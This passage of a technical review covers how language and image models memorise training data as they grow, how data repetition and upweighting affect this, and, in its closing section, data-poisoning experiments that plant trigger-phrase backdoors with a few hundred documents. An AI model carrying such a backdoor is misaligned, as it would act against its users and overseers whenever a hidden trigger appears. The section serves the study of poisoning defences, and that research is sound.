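| Web text | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | 6.8 times as much |

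The exponents for conversations and code are uncertain because they are based on only five model sizes. For code, the interval for a tenfold increase in model size runs from 1.4 to 5.2 times as much memorisation. Memorisation rises most steeply for web text, but from a very low level. The model with 1.5 billion parameters memorised 0.039% of the web sequences and 3.72% of the code. Based on the fitted exponents, a model ten times as large would memorise about 0.27% of the web text and 10% of the code.

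The power law fitted all three datasets better than a logarithmic line. This can be consistent with the GPT-Neo result, because a share that starts near zero and can't exceed 100% has to curve upwards at first and flatten later, but it can look straight over a limited range in the middle. The fine-tuned models were mostly near the bottom of such a curve, while GPT-Neo's scores on repeated text were in the middle.

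Larger models memorise most of what smaller ones do, and more. The 14-billion-parameter model had memorised 93–95% of the sequences that the smallest model had, plus many others. In pre-training, rare passages make up a growing share of the extra sequences that larger models memorise, as Prashanth and colleagues found for Pythia.

### Removing the text a model is likely to memorise

Borkar and colleagues also tested whether developers could remove the riskiest sequences before fine-tuning. They trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using three kinds of measurements taken before fine-tuning: how compressible the text is, how well the model already predicts it, and how easily the model fits it, judged partly by how much one gradient step lowers its loss. They then removed the sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter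 model again. The table shows the percentage of sequences it memorised.

| Fine-tuning data | All data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 2.90 |
| Code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 1.87 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Web text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

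Removing the riskiest 10% did little harm to quality. Perplexity on held-out text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on each of five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. This supports the view that developers can avoid much verbatim memorisation with little loss of quality. It is weaker evidence against Feldman's argument, because a loss on rare cases could go unnoticed in average scores.

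The method would probably work less well for larger models. When Borkar and colleagues inspected only the riskiest 1% of sequences, they tended to find a smaller share of all memorised sequences as models grew, most clearly for code. This is because a larger model memorises more sequences, while the number inspected stays the same.

### Does a larger model have more room?

There are four possible reasons why larger models memorise more. A larger model may have more room to store text, learn each text after seeing it fewer times, forget less afterwards, or predict ordinary text so well that it has less left to store.

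The evidence that larger models memorise more because they have more capacity comes from experiments in which the number of bits a model could store grew roughly in proportion to its parameters. But even these experiments do not always separate capacity from learning speed. Basareh and colleagues point out that an earlier study of fact memorisation based its capacity estimates on 50 to 200 epochs, although the models' recall kept improving for up to 1,000, so a small model that seemed to have reached its capacity may only have been learning slowly.

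Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the Qwen results either. The fine-tuning data contained 128 million tokens, or 384 million bits at 3 bits per token. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with half a billion parameters could hold about 1.8 billion bits. The smallest Qwen model could therefore have stored the whole dataset several times over, but by the fitted trend it memorised only about 2% of the code. Pre-training may already have used up much of its capacity. Even so, it was fine-tuned for only one epoch, while models in the capacity experiments needed hundreds of exposures.

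### Do larger models fit text faster?

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted how many passes through the data each model needed to predict 90% of the tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes, even when every model used the same learning rate. Larger models also predicted more of the training data correctly before held-out perplexity began to rise, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference.

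One exception involved models trained to fill in deleted tokens. On the Wikipedia data, the smaller ones reached low levels of accuracy sooner, but the larger ones reached high levels sooner.

These experiments measure memorisation by next-token accuracy, which also rises as a model gets better at predicting language in general. This matters less at the 90% threshold, since models usually predict far fewer than 90% of tokens correctly in text they haven't seen. But the team set lower thresholds for a corpus of 39 billion tokens, which was too large to train on for many epochs. Larger models may have progressed faster on that corpus mostly because they predict language better.

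Eichin and colleagues say that their results for the Pythia family contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster. However, they used a separate sample for each model, drawn from the texts it could recite at the end of training. A larger model's sample can include harder texts that a smaller model never memorised, which would hide an advantage in speed. Tirumala's team, by contrast, compared all models on the same data.

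Two other studies support the idea that larger models fit their data faster. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that larger Pythia models memorised faster when every size had the same data budget, but were slower to correctly extend what they had learned to related items in a taxonomy. In *TRAP*'s fine-tuning experiments, size mostly affected how fast models memorised, and models of every size memorised the details they couldn't learn from a pattern.

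In one series of models in *TRAP*, the largest appeared to memorise less than the smallest, but it had trained at a tenth of the smallest model's learning rate. Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models, so comparing models trained this way can understate the effect of size on memorisation.

In Song and Ye's formula for small transformers, the time needed to memorise a dataset depends on how much of the model's capacity the dataset would fill. A larger model could therefore fit the same data faster than a smaller one, even when the data would fill only a small part of the smaller model's capacity.

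### Do larger models forget less?

To measure forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues took a partly trained model, trained it once on a held-out set of text, and then resumed ordinary training. The model's accuracy on that text fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The level it settled at, which they call the forgetting baseline, was higher in larger models.

The baseline includes every token a model would have predicted correctly without training on the text, and larger models predict more of these tokens. A higher baseline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models retain more. A fair comparison would subtract the accuracy of an otherwise identical model trained without the text.

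Other evidence does suggest that larger models forget less. Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala's team on this, and Bordt and colleagues' larger OLMo model lost its advantage on benchmark questions only after training on more new text.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compared models of several sizes after training them to the same loss, which removed most of the difference in how well they predicted. When the models were then trained on a new task, the larger ones still lost less of their earlier performance. The paper attributes this to spare capacity. Consistent with that, a model with 6 million parameters forgot more after longer pre-training, which would have left it with less unused capacity.

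These experiments measure overall performance on the pre-training data, so they don't show that larger models retain particular passages better. Larger models usually reach a given loss after less training, so they may have had less to store. Size also mattered less than the training method, since penalising changes in the model's predictions on pre-training text prevented most of the forgetting.

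### Does better prediction leave less to store?

The GPT-2 control shows that larger models don't complete most of these passages through prediction alone, but better prediction could still help them memorise. Suppose a small model needs 3 bits per token to encode a 50-token passage it hasn't seen, and a larger one needs 2.5. The small model would have to store about 150 bits to reproduce the passage reliably, and the larger one only about 125.

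With exact matching, small differences compound over the 50 tokens, so any of the four explanations could have a modest effect on each token and still produce a large difference in extraction.

The best evidence that better language prediction helps models memorise comes from models of a fixed size. Huang and colleagues found that Pythia models memorised more from text inserted late in training, when they were better at predicting language.

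In the Qwen study, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could already predict only a minority of the sequences it memorised. Depending on the dataset, between 1% and 27% of them had an average loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning. In four of the six datasets, the largest group of memorised sequences started with a higher loss that dropped unusually far after one gradient step. These results concern which texts a model memorises, and larger models could memorise more of them for a different reason.

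Size also seems to help models memorise exact wording more than content. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that fine-tuned models' scores for reproducing the original text grew as $N^{0.27}$, where $N is the number of parameters, while their scores for recovering the same content from paraphrased prompts grew as $N^{0.11}$. Ten times the parameters would raise the first score by a factor of about 1.9 and the second by about 1.3. If larger models memorised more only because they were better at language, we might expect similar gains on the paraphrased prompts.

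### Size thresholds in diffusion models

The effect of size is clearest in diffusion models. If the set of training images is fixed, a large enough model can copy those images instead of producing new ones.

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) studied this switch in artificial data made of several clusters. The model had $M$ components, each of which could store one training example or describe a whole cluster. As $M$ increased with the number of training examples $N$ held fixed, the model generalised until $M$ reached about four-fifths of $N$, then quickly began to copy training examples. With 200 examples, the switch would come at about 160 components.

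Their explanation compares the training losses of two possible solutions. One stores $M$ of the examples exactly and ignores the rest. The other learns the clusters and stores no examples. Compared with a model that stores everything, their extra losses are approximately

$$\underbrace{C\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)d\sigma^2}_{\text{storing } M \text{ examples}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{g\,d\sigma^2}_{\text{learning the clusters}}.$$

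Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma^2$ is the spread within a cluster, and $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2. The number $g$ is the fraction of that spread which noise hides from a model that knows only the clusters, averaged over the noise levels used in training. Adding components lowers the loss from storing examples but not the loss from learning the clusters. The two are equal when

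$$M_* = N\left(1-\frac{g}{C}\right).$$

The critical size therefore grows in proportion to the training set. This proportional growth is partly built into the design, since each component can store exactly one example. The value of four-fifths is partly fitted, because the team chose how to weight the noise levels to match the switches they observed. But the same weighting accurately predicted the switch in settings they had left out of the fit.

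Real image generators behave differently. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on training sets of 10 to 100,000 images. For each model size, they estimated a critical training-set size, around which the generated images stop depending strongly on which photographs are in the training set. On ImageNet, half of the generated images were copies when the training set was about a quarter of the critical size, and none were copies when it was just above the critical size. The table gives their estimates for CIFAR-10.

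| Parameters | Critical training-set size |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 410 images |
| 6.7 million | 850 images |
| 20 million | 1,330 images |
| 44 million | 1,842 images |
| 83 million | 2,380 images |

With 500 training images, the smallest model should produce almost no copies, and the largest should produce copies more than half the time. The critical training set size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.41 on this dataset, and the exponent ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across all four datasets. Doubling the training set therefore multiplies the model size at which copying begins by 4 to 9, compared with 2 in the artificial setting.

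The larger models' higher thresholds could come from either greater capacity or faster fitting. All the models near the threshold trained for the same 10,000 steps. Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models start copying after a training time proportional to the number of photographs, and that wider networks start sooner. If training stops at a fixed step, a wider network will therefore have begun to copy from a larger set than a narrower one, even if the narrower one has spare capacity. Pai and colleagues found that the critical training-set size was roughly proportional to network width, as expected if the time to memorise is inversely proportional to width. Training the smaller models for much longer would test this explanation. If their critical size rose to match that of the larger models, speed would explain the difference.

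### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could plant the same texts in the training data of two language models, one with 100 million parameters and one with a billion, then try to remove the possible causes of the gap in memorisation one at a time. The texts should include both ordinary prose and random strings, which no model can predict without memorising them. Researchers would also need to train a copy of each model without the planted texts, to isolate what the model learned from them.

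| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| More room | Fill the larger model's extra capacity with other random strings | The gap shrinks |
| Faster fitting | Reduce the weight of the planted texts in the larger model until one showing helps both models equally | The gap shrinks |
| Less forgetting | Test both models immediately after the last of several closely spaced showings | The gap is smaller than after further training |
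| Better prediction | Compare checkpoints with the same held-out loss | The gap shrinks for prose but not for random strings |

Filling the extra capacity is the hardest part. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger model can hold about 3.2 billion more bits, or 4.6 million of the 64-token strings that Morris and colleagues used. Showing each string 100 times would take about 29 billion training tokens, and the strings would have to keep appearing so that the model didn't forget them. A control model should train on the same number of random tokens without repeats. This would cause similar interference, but storing the tokens would bring little benefit, so any difference between the two models would be due to the lost capacity.

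The explanations may overlap. If filling the larger model's spare capacity also made it fit more slowly and forget more, then faster fitting and less forgetting would be ways that spare capacity increases memorisation, rather than rival causes.

### When the data grows with the model

Most of these comparisons keep the training data fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more text. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model's capacity per token is the same at every size.

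Enlarging an image generator and its training set together should reduce copying. Pai and colleagues' critical training-set size grows only two- to threefold when the model has ten times as many parameters. If the training set also grows tenfold, its ratio to the critical size rises three- to fivefold.

When a language model and its training data grow together, the effect on memorisation of a text depends on how often that text appears in the added data. A private record with a few copies usually gains none when the corpus grows. The larger model learns more from each copy but also has longer to forget it, and the Hubble results suggest that these effects can largely offset each other. A famous novel, however, probably gains copies and quotations from the added web pages. If its copies increase in proportion to the corpus, the gaps between them stay the same length, and the larger model learns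 more from each copy and is trained on more copies. Scaling up both model and data should therefore increase the memorisation of popular texts much more than that of rare ones.

The share of the data that a model memorises can also fall while the total amount rises. Suppose a model with a billion parameters memorises 1% of 20 billion tokens, or 200 million tokens. A model ten times as large that memorises only 0.5% of 200 billion tokens would memorise a billion. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* reports such a net increase in the number of memorised sequences, despite better data cleaning. The share better indicates how often a random training passage can be extracted, but someone trying to extract as much text as possible would get more from the larger model.

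## What happens when some data is sampled more often

Developers usually upweight a source so that the model learns more from text they consider valuable. But the extra weight applies to every page in the source, including pages that nobody wants the model to reproduce verbatim. Upweighting can make the model more accurate, or it can mainly help the model recall the examples it was trained on.

### Two ways to apply a weight

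Suppose example $i$ normally has probability $p_i$ of being the next one drawn, and a developer gives it weight $w_i$. If the developer draws examples in proportion to $w_ip_i$, the expected gradient is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_ip_i\nabla L_i}{\sum_i w_ip_i}.$$

If the developer keeps the original sampling and multiplies each loss by $w_i$, the expected gradient is the numerator alone. The denominator is the same for every example, so it only rescales the step, and both methods move the parameters in the same direction on average.

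Sampling a text three times produces three separate updates, while tripling its loss produces one larger update. Suppose each ordinary step on a text closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the model's current predictions and a perfect fit. If that fraction is a tenth, three steps leave 0.9³, or about 73%, of the gap, and one step with triple the loss leaves 70%. If the fraction is a half, three steps leave an eighth of the gap, but one step with triple the loss overshoots the perfect fit by half the original gap. Large loss weights can therefore make training unstable. Many developers cap the length of the gradient, as *Olmo 3* describes, which would also reduce the effect of a very large weight.

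Sampling data more often and increasing its loss weight also differ in how evenly they treat documents. Suppose a random sampler draws each page twice on average. Tripling the sampling rate raises the average to six, so only 0.2% of pages never appear. Tripling the loss weight leaves the average at two, so 14% of pages never appear and the others count triple each time they are drawn. When developers repeat a page, they can also reword each copy, which they can't do with a loss weight.

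### Why developers repeat their best text

Developers can usually find more web pages, but sources such as Wikipedia are limited in size. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2. As training runs get longer, such sources make up a smaller share of the training data unless developers repeat them.

Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. The developer could filter the pool and use the best quarter once. Using the best 5% three times and the next 10% once would also supply 250 billion tokens. The second mixture contains better text on average but only 150 billion unique tokens.

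The Olmo 3 team compared these approaches by training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with as much repetition as a 4.51-trillion-token run would need. Repeating higher-quality text more often worked better than plain filtering at every level of repetition they tried. The filtered mixtures also repeated text, so the result shows that concentrating repeats on the best text is better than spreading them evenly. It doesn't show whether repeated text is better than new text of the same quality, or how much more the models memorised.

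Strict selection also has drawbacks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that training on unfiltered web text without repeats worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, although a compromise was probably best. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough computation, training on an unfiltered pool works best. The benefit of favouring the best text may therefore shrink as training budgets grow relative to the supply of text.

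The best number of copies also depends on the subject. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text one to seven times, mixed with web text that was not repeated. Held-out loss was lowest at about five copies for mathematics and at fewer copies for the other three subjects.

They explain the optimum with a simplified linear model. In slightly rearranged form, the expected error on a fact that occurs $m$ times in the data, after $r$ passes, is

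$$\underbrace{s(1-a)^{2r}}_{\text{not yet learned}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1-(1-a)^r\bigr)^2}_{\text{noise fitted}}.$$

Here $s$ is the error before training, $a$ is the fraction of the remaining gap that each pass closes, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the examples. More passes reduce the first term and increase the second. With $s=1$, $a=0.3$ and $\sigma^2/m=0.25$, the error is lowest after about 4.5 passes. With four times as much noise, it is lowest after about two passes.

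In the experiments, the best number of copies of a subject's text had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest held-out loss the models reached on that subject. This fits the idea that more predictable text can usefully be repeated more times, but the correlation mostly reflects differences between four subjects. Each extra copy also replaced web text, so the best number partly reflects the benefit of giving the subject a larger share of the mixture.

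Larger models did best with slightly more copies when training tokens per parameter stayed the same, but with fewer when total tokens stayed the same. Lovelace and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They found that the overfitting penalty grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model capacity to unique data. That ratio stays constant when the data grows with the model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because quadrupling the unique data for a model of fixed size hardly changed the best number of copies in Li and colleagues' experiments.

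### Damage from a small, heavily repeated share

Much heavier repetition can harm the whole model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens. Typically, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small subset repeated many times. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. When an 800-million-parameter model saw the subset about 100 times, its held-out loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model.

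Some rough arithmetic suggests why memorising the subset can lower the overall training loss while making the model worse. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half the size has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated text perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

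$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98,$$

which is slightly below 2.0.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the subset but needs much of its capacity to do so. Morris and colleagues' later capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter makes it possible to check this. At a loss of 2.0, each token takes about 2.9 bits to store.

| Copies of each text | Unique tokens in the subset | Share of the model's capacity needed to store it |
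|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 100% |
| 100 | 100 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1% |

By this estimate, storing the most harmful subset would take only a tenth of the model's capacity, but the model performed as if it had lost more than half its parameters. Either ordinary text takes up much more capacity than random strings, or memorising it also disrupts other abilities.

There is evidence that repeating a subset of the training data disrupts a model's ability to copy from earlier in the text. The team tested this ability by measuring how well models predicted a paragraph that appeared 11 times in a row in the prompt. When the repeated subset made up 3% of training, the most harmful number of repeats made some models copy only as well as models a third of their size. It harmed ordinary held-out loss only as much as losing at most 15% of the parameters would.

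Repetition also weakened induction heads, pairs of attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. One very small model trained with 10% repeated data gave a probability below 4% to completing "Pot" as "Potters", a name already used several times in the passage, compared with more than 97% for a control model.

The team extrapolated from these experiments and predicted that even two copies could significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This assumed that training stayed at 100 billion tokens, and they expected less damage with longer training. Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerated repetition at least as well as smaller ones when the training data grew with model size, which supports this caveat.

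### When a weight is too small to help

A source can also make up too small a share of the training data for a model to learn anything from it, as Gu and colleagues showed in experiments with invented biographies. They also predicted where this threshold lies by comparing learning to packing a knapsack.

Suppose a collection of facts makes up a share $r$ of the training data, and each fact has frequency $p$ within the collection. Storing one more bit about these facts lowers the overall loss by about $rp$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $AM^{-\alpha}$, using that bit for web text instead lowers the overall loss by $(1-r)\alpha AM^{-\alpha-1}$. Storing the facts is therefore worthwhile when

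$$rp>(1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If all the facts are equally common, they reach this threshold together, so slightly increasing their share of the training data can take a model from learning almost none of them to learning most of them. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in 1.28 million invented biographies when the biographies made up 30% of its training data, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

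For a small collection, the frequency at which a fact must appear in the whole corpus to be learned should fall as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $M$ is model size. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

Discarding some of the facts can help a model learn the rest. When biographies made up 30% of the training data, they already lowered average accuracy on other tasks by about 2 percentage points. When the team kept a random 56% of the biographies, each remaining biography appeared about 1.8 times as often for the same share of training. The model then recalled about 40% of the facts in the full collection, with an acceptable effect on other tasks. When the team kept 62.5%, recall fell back almost to zero.

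This gain is in recall, since nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from a general rule. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they taught models to calculate the slope between two points, using new random numbers in each example. When these examples made up a large enough share of the training data, the models could answer new slope questions.

The threshold also limits what developers can learn from small test models. Li and colleagues suggest using these models to choose a safe number of copies for a larger model with the same number of tokens per parameter. This makes sense for avoiding overfitting, but a sampling weight too low for a small model to learn the material may be high enough for a larger one.

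### A randomised test of single documents

The Pile gives its sources weights of up to 3, and its creators chose the held-out documents at random. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this natural experiment to estimate how much including and upweighting a document affected Pythia 6.9B's memorisation of it.

They compared up to 1,000 training documents and 1,000 held-out documents from each of the Pile's 22 parts, using the regression

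$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta D_i+\epsilon_i.$$

$Y_i$ is the memorisation score of document $i$, $D_i$ is 1 for training documents and 0 for held-out ones, and $\epsilon_i$ covers all other differences. Because the split was random, $\beta$ estimates the effect of training on the document at its assigned weight. The main score is the average loss on the 20% of tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, so a negative $\beta$ is a sign of memorisation.

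| Part of the Pile | Held-out score | Training score | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.40 | 5.38 | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 |
| Books3 | 5.34 | 5.23 | −0.10 | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| GitHub | 3.36 | 3.19 | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.02 |
| Hacker News | 7.11 | 7.04 | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.01 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.63 | 6.50 | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.02 |
| Enron emails | 5.82 | 5.37 | −0.45 | −0.62 to −0.28 |

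The intervals for 19 of the 22 parts include zero, and the Enron emails are the only large exception. There is probably some effect overall, because the difference is negative for 18 of the 22 parts. If training had no effect on the scores, a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in 200 times. But the effect is small compared with the differences between sources. The team found similar results with total loss, next-token accuracy and exact 10-token completions.

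Wei and colleagues relate the result to the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft, in which the newspaper alleges that the developers upsampled its articles. They conclude that upsampling doesn't by itself imply memorisation. This is fair for small weights, and the study may overstate their effect because it compares weights of up to 3 with a weight of zero. $\beta$ therefore includes the effect of training on the document once as well as the effect of the extra copies.

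The result gives little evidence about larger weights. In the Hubble experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model could not reproduce planted Wikipedia passages until the training data contained 16 copies of them, so three copies would be unlikely to produce much recitation. Developers now repeat some pages up to seven times, and a page that already has several copies on the web can easily exceed 16 copies in the training data.

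Comparing scores on training and held-out articles also understates the effect of upweighting a whole source. When a model trains on Wikipedia three times, held-out Wikipedia articles become easier to predict too, because they share phrases with the repeated ones. Both scores fall, and the difference between them barely changes. An average over 1,000 documents can also hide a few that the model has memorised well.

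### Why upweighting can fail in classifiers

Developers often upweight rare groups to make an image classifier more accurate on them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that this fails in overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training label.

One of their tasks was to decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training data were men, so a classifier could do well on average by relying on features that indicate gender. Such features are called spurious because they predict the label in most of the training data but have no real connection with it. The researchers divided the images into four groups by hair colour and gender, and gave the groups equal total weight by multiplying each example's loss by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$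 is its group's share of the data.

The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the group it handled worst. Larger networks fitted every training image, including the blond men, but their error rate on new images from the worst group rose above 60%. They had memorised the rare examples without learning to recognise blond hair in men. When the team instead discarded images from the larger groups until all four were the same size, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. It used only 3.4% of the training data, and its average error was about the same as the smallest network's.

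A linear classifier shows why the weights stop mattering. Late in training, the logistic loss on a correctly classified example is approximately $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin by which the classifier gets it right. Multiplying that loss by $w$ gives

$$we^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. If the classifier can separate all the training examples, the margins grow without limit as training continues, so a difference of 4.6 becomes negligible. Training approaches the same solution, the maximum-margin classifier, with or without the weights.

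That classifier also has the smallest sum of squared parameters among those that separate the examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, each input has a core feature related to the true label, a spurious feature, and many random features that the classifier can use to memorise individual examples. Memorising an example increases the sum of squares, so the classifier with the smallest sum tends to be the one that memorises the fewest examples.

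Relying on the spurious feature means memorising the minority examples, where that feature gives the wrong answer. Relying on the core feature means memorising the examples in every group for which that feature is too noisy. For some constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, the sums of squares satisfy

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

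where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the total, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the overall strength of the random features.

Suppose there are 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority, and the core feature is too noisy for 16% of each group.

| Training data | Memorised if relying on the spurious feature | Memorised if relying on the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples | 300 | 480 |
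| All 3,000, with the minority upweighted | 300 | 480 |
| 300 minority and 300 majority examples | 300 | 96 |

Upweighting doesn't change either number, so relying on the spurious feature still requires less memorisation. Discarding most of the majority reverses the comparison.

The theorem covers cases where at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority, but the researchers found the same pattern in simulations with a 90% majority. The argument also requires training to continue until the model fits every example. Strong regularisation, which limits the size of the parameters, can make upweighting work again. A language model that sees most text once is far from fitting all of it, so weights still affect what it learns. The classifier result is more relevant to a small fine-tuning set, or to a source repeated so often that the model's training loss on it approaches zero.

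### Sampling memorised examples less often

Developers can reduce an example's weight once the model has learned it, instead of fixing the weights in advance. Ghosh and colleagues do this with memorisation-aware training, which temporarily leaves out the strings with the lowest loss. After each epoch, they calculate the share of test strings whose loss has risen since the previous epoch, then leave out the same share of training strings. For example, if the loss has risen on 200 of 1,000 test strings, they leave out the 20% of training strings with the lowest loss. A string returns to training if the model begins to forget it.

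The researchers measure what they call contextual memorisation, which begins when a string's training loss falls below the lowest loss the model could reach on it by learning from the other strings. If $\ell^*$ is that lowest loss and $\ell$ is the training loss, the score is

$$\frac{\ell^*-\ell}{\ell^*}.$$

A string with $\ell^*=0.5$ and $\ell=0.4$ scores 0.2. A string that a model predicts well only because it follows common rules scores zero.

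Across several artificial languages, the method reduced this score at the epoch with the lowest test loss. Test loss also varied less between strings, and training used fewer examples. Deduplication worked less well, because a model can memorise one string sooner than another even when both appear equally often.

The main experiments use the test strings to decide what to leave out, which would normally make the test results too favourable, but memorisation still fell when the team used a separate validation set. A larger limitation is that most of the evidence comes from artificial languages, although the team also reports benefits on natural text. The method also removes easy strings first, so it gives random secrets little early protection.

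### Where accuracy ends and recall begins

Upweighting improves accuracy as long as the model can still learn patterns from the repeated documents that apply to other documents of the same kind. After that, extra weight lowers the loss on the repeated documents but not on held-out ones from the same source, so the model only gets better at recalling what it was trained on. That may still be useful for facts such as dates of birth, preferably stated in varied wording. For a rare group in a classification task, it is a failure, because the model misclassifies new examples even though it gets the training examples right.

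Existing studies show only parts of this boundary. Li and colleagues measured when repetition stops improving held-out loss, but not how much the models had memorised by then. Wei and colleagues measured memorisation, but only at weights up to 3.

A combined experiment could randomly assign documents from one source to appear between 0 and 64 times in the same training run, with a random secret planted in each. This would show how memorisation grows with weight. Accuracy would need separate runs, because documents with a high weight also help the model predict those with a low one. In each run, the source would have the same share of training but consist of exact copies, reworded copies or new documents:

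| Result as the number of copies rises | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Exact copies lower held-out loss nearly as much as new documents do | The extra weight still improves accuracy |
| Only new documents keep lowering held-out loss | Exact copies now add only recall |
| Reworded copies lower held-out loss as much as exact ones, and the secrets become harder to extract | Developers can get the same accuracy with less verbatim memorisation |

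The rewording would have to keep the secrets but change the text around them, so that the last comparison doesn't simply reflect their removal. Researchers should also repeat the experiment at several model sizes, with the same number of tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can benefit from slightly more copies, but they also memorise more from each copy. As model size increases, the weight that gives the best accuracy could therefore rise while the weight at which secrets become extractable falls.

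## Whether backdoor learning depends on the number or the share of poisoned examples

Because a backdoor is a rule that has to work on new prompts, dilution may affect it differently from a stored text. Earlier work on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. If the share is what matters, an attacker needs more poisoned examples as the corpus grows, so larger corpora give some protection. If only the number matters, they give none. The possible answers lie on a scale:

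$$N^*\propto D^{\gamma},$$

where $N^*$ is the number of poisoned examples needed and $D$ is the size of the corpus. A constant share corresponds to $\gamma=1$ and a constant number to $\gamma=0$. At $\gamma=0.5$, a corpus 100 times as large would require ten times as many poisoned examples.

### Pre-training with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

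The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to 300 unseen prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how thinly they were spread in the runs with the usual amount of text.

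| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The poisoned share of the training data fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and 250 documents were still enough. But larger models may also learn more from each document, which could hide an effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the clean data are more informative because they keep the model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed in the half-size corpus, where they made up about 0.0028% of the tokens, while 250 succeeded in the double-size corpus at a lower share of about 0.0018%.

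These results rule out a constant share, but they don't show that the number is exactly constant. In every setting, the minimum lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 as the corpus grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. That allows any $\gamma$ up to about 0.24. At a fixed model size, the clean data varied only fourfold, which allows a $\gamma$ as high as 0.66.

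In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the number a model had seen when the backdoor took effect was about the same whatever the size of the model or corpus.

### Dense batches and later clean training

In a second set of experiments, Souly's team resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. This time the backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

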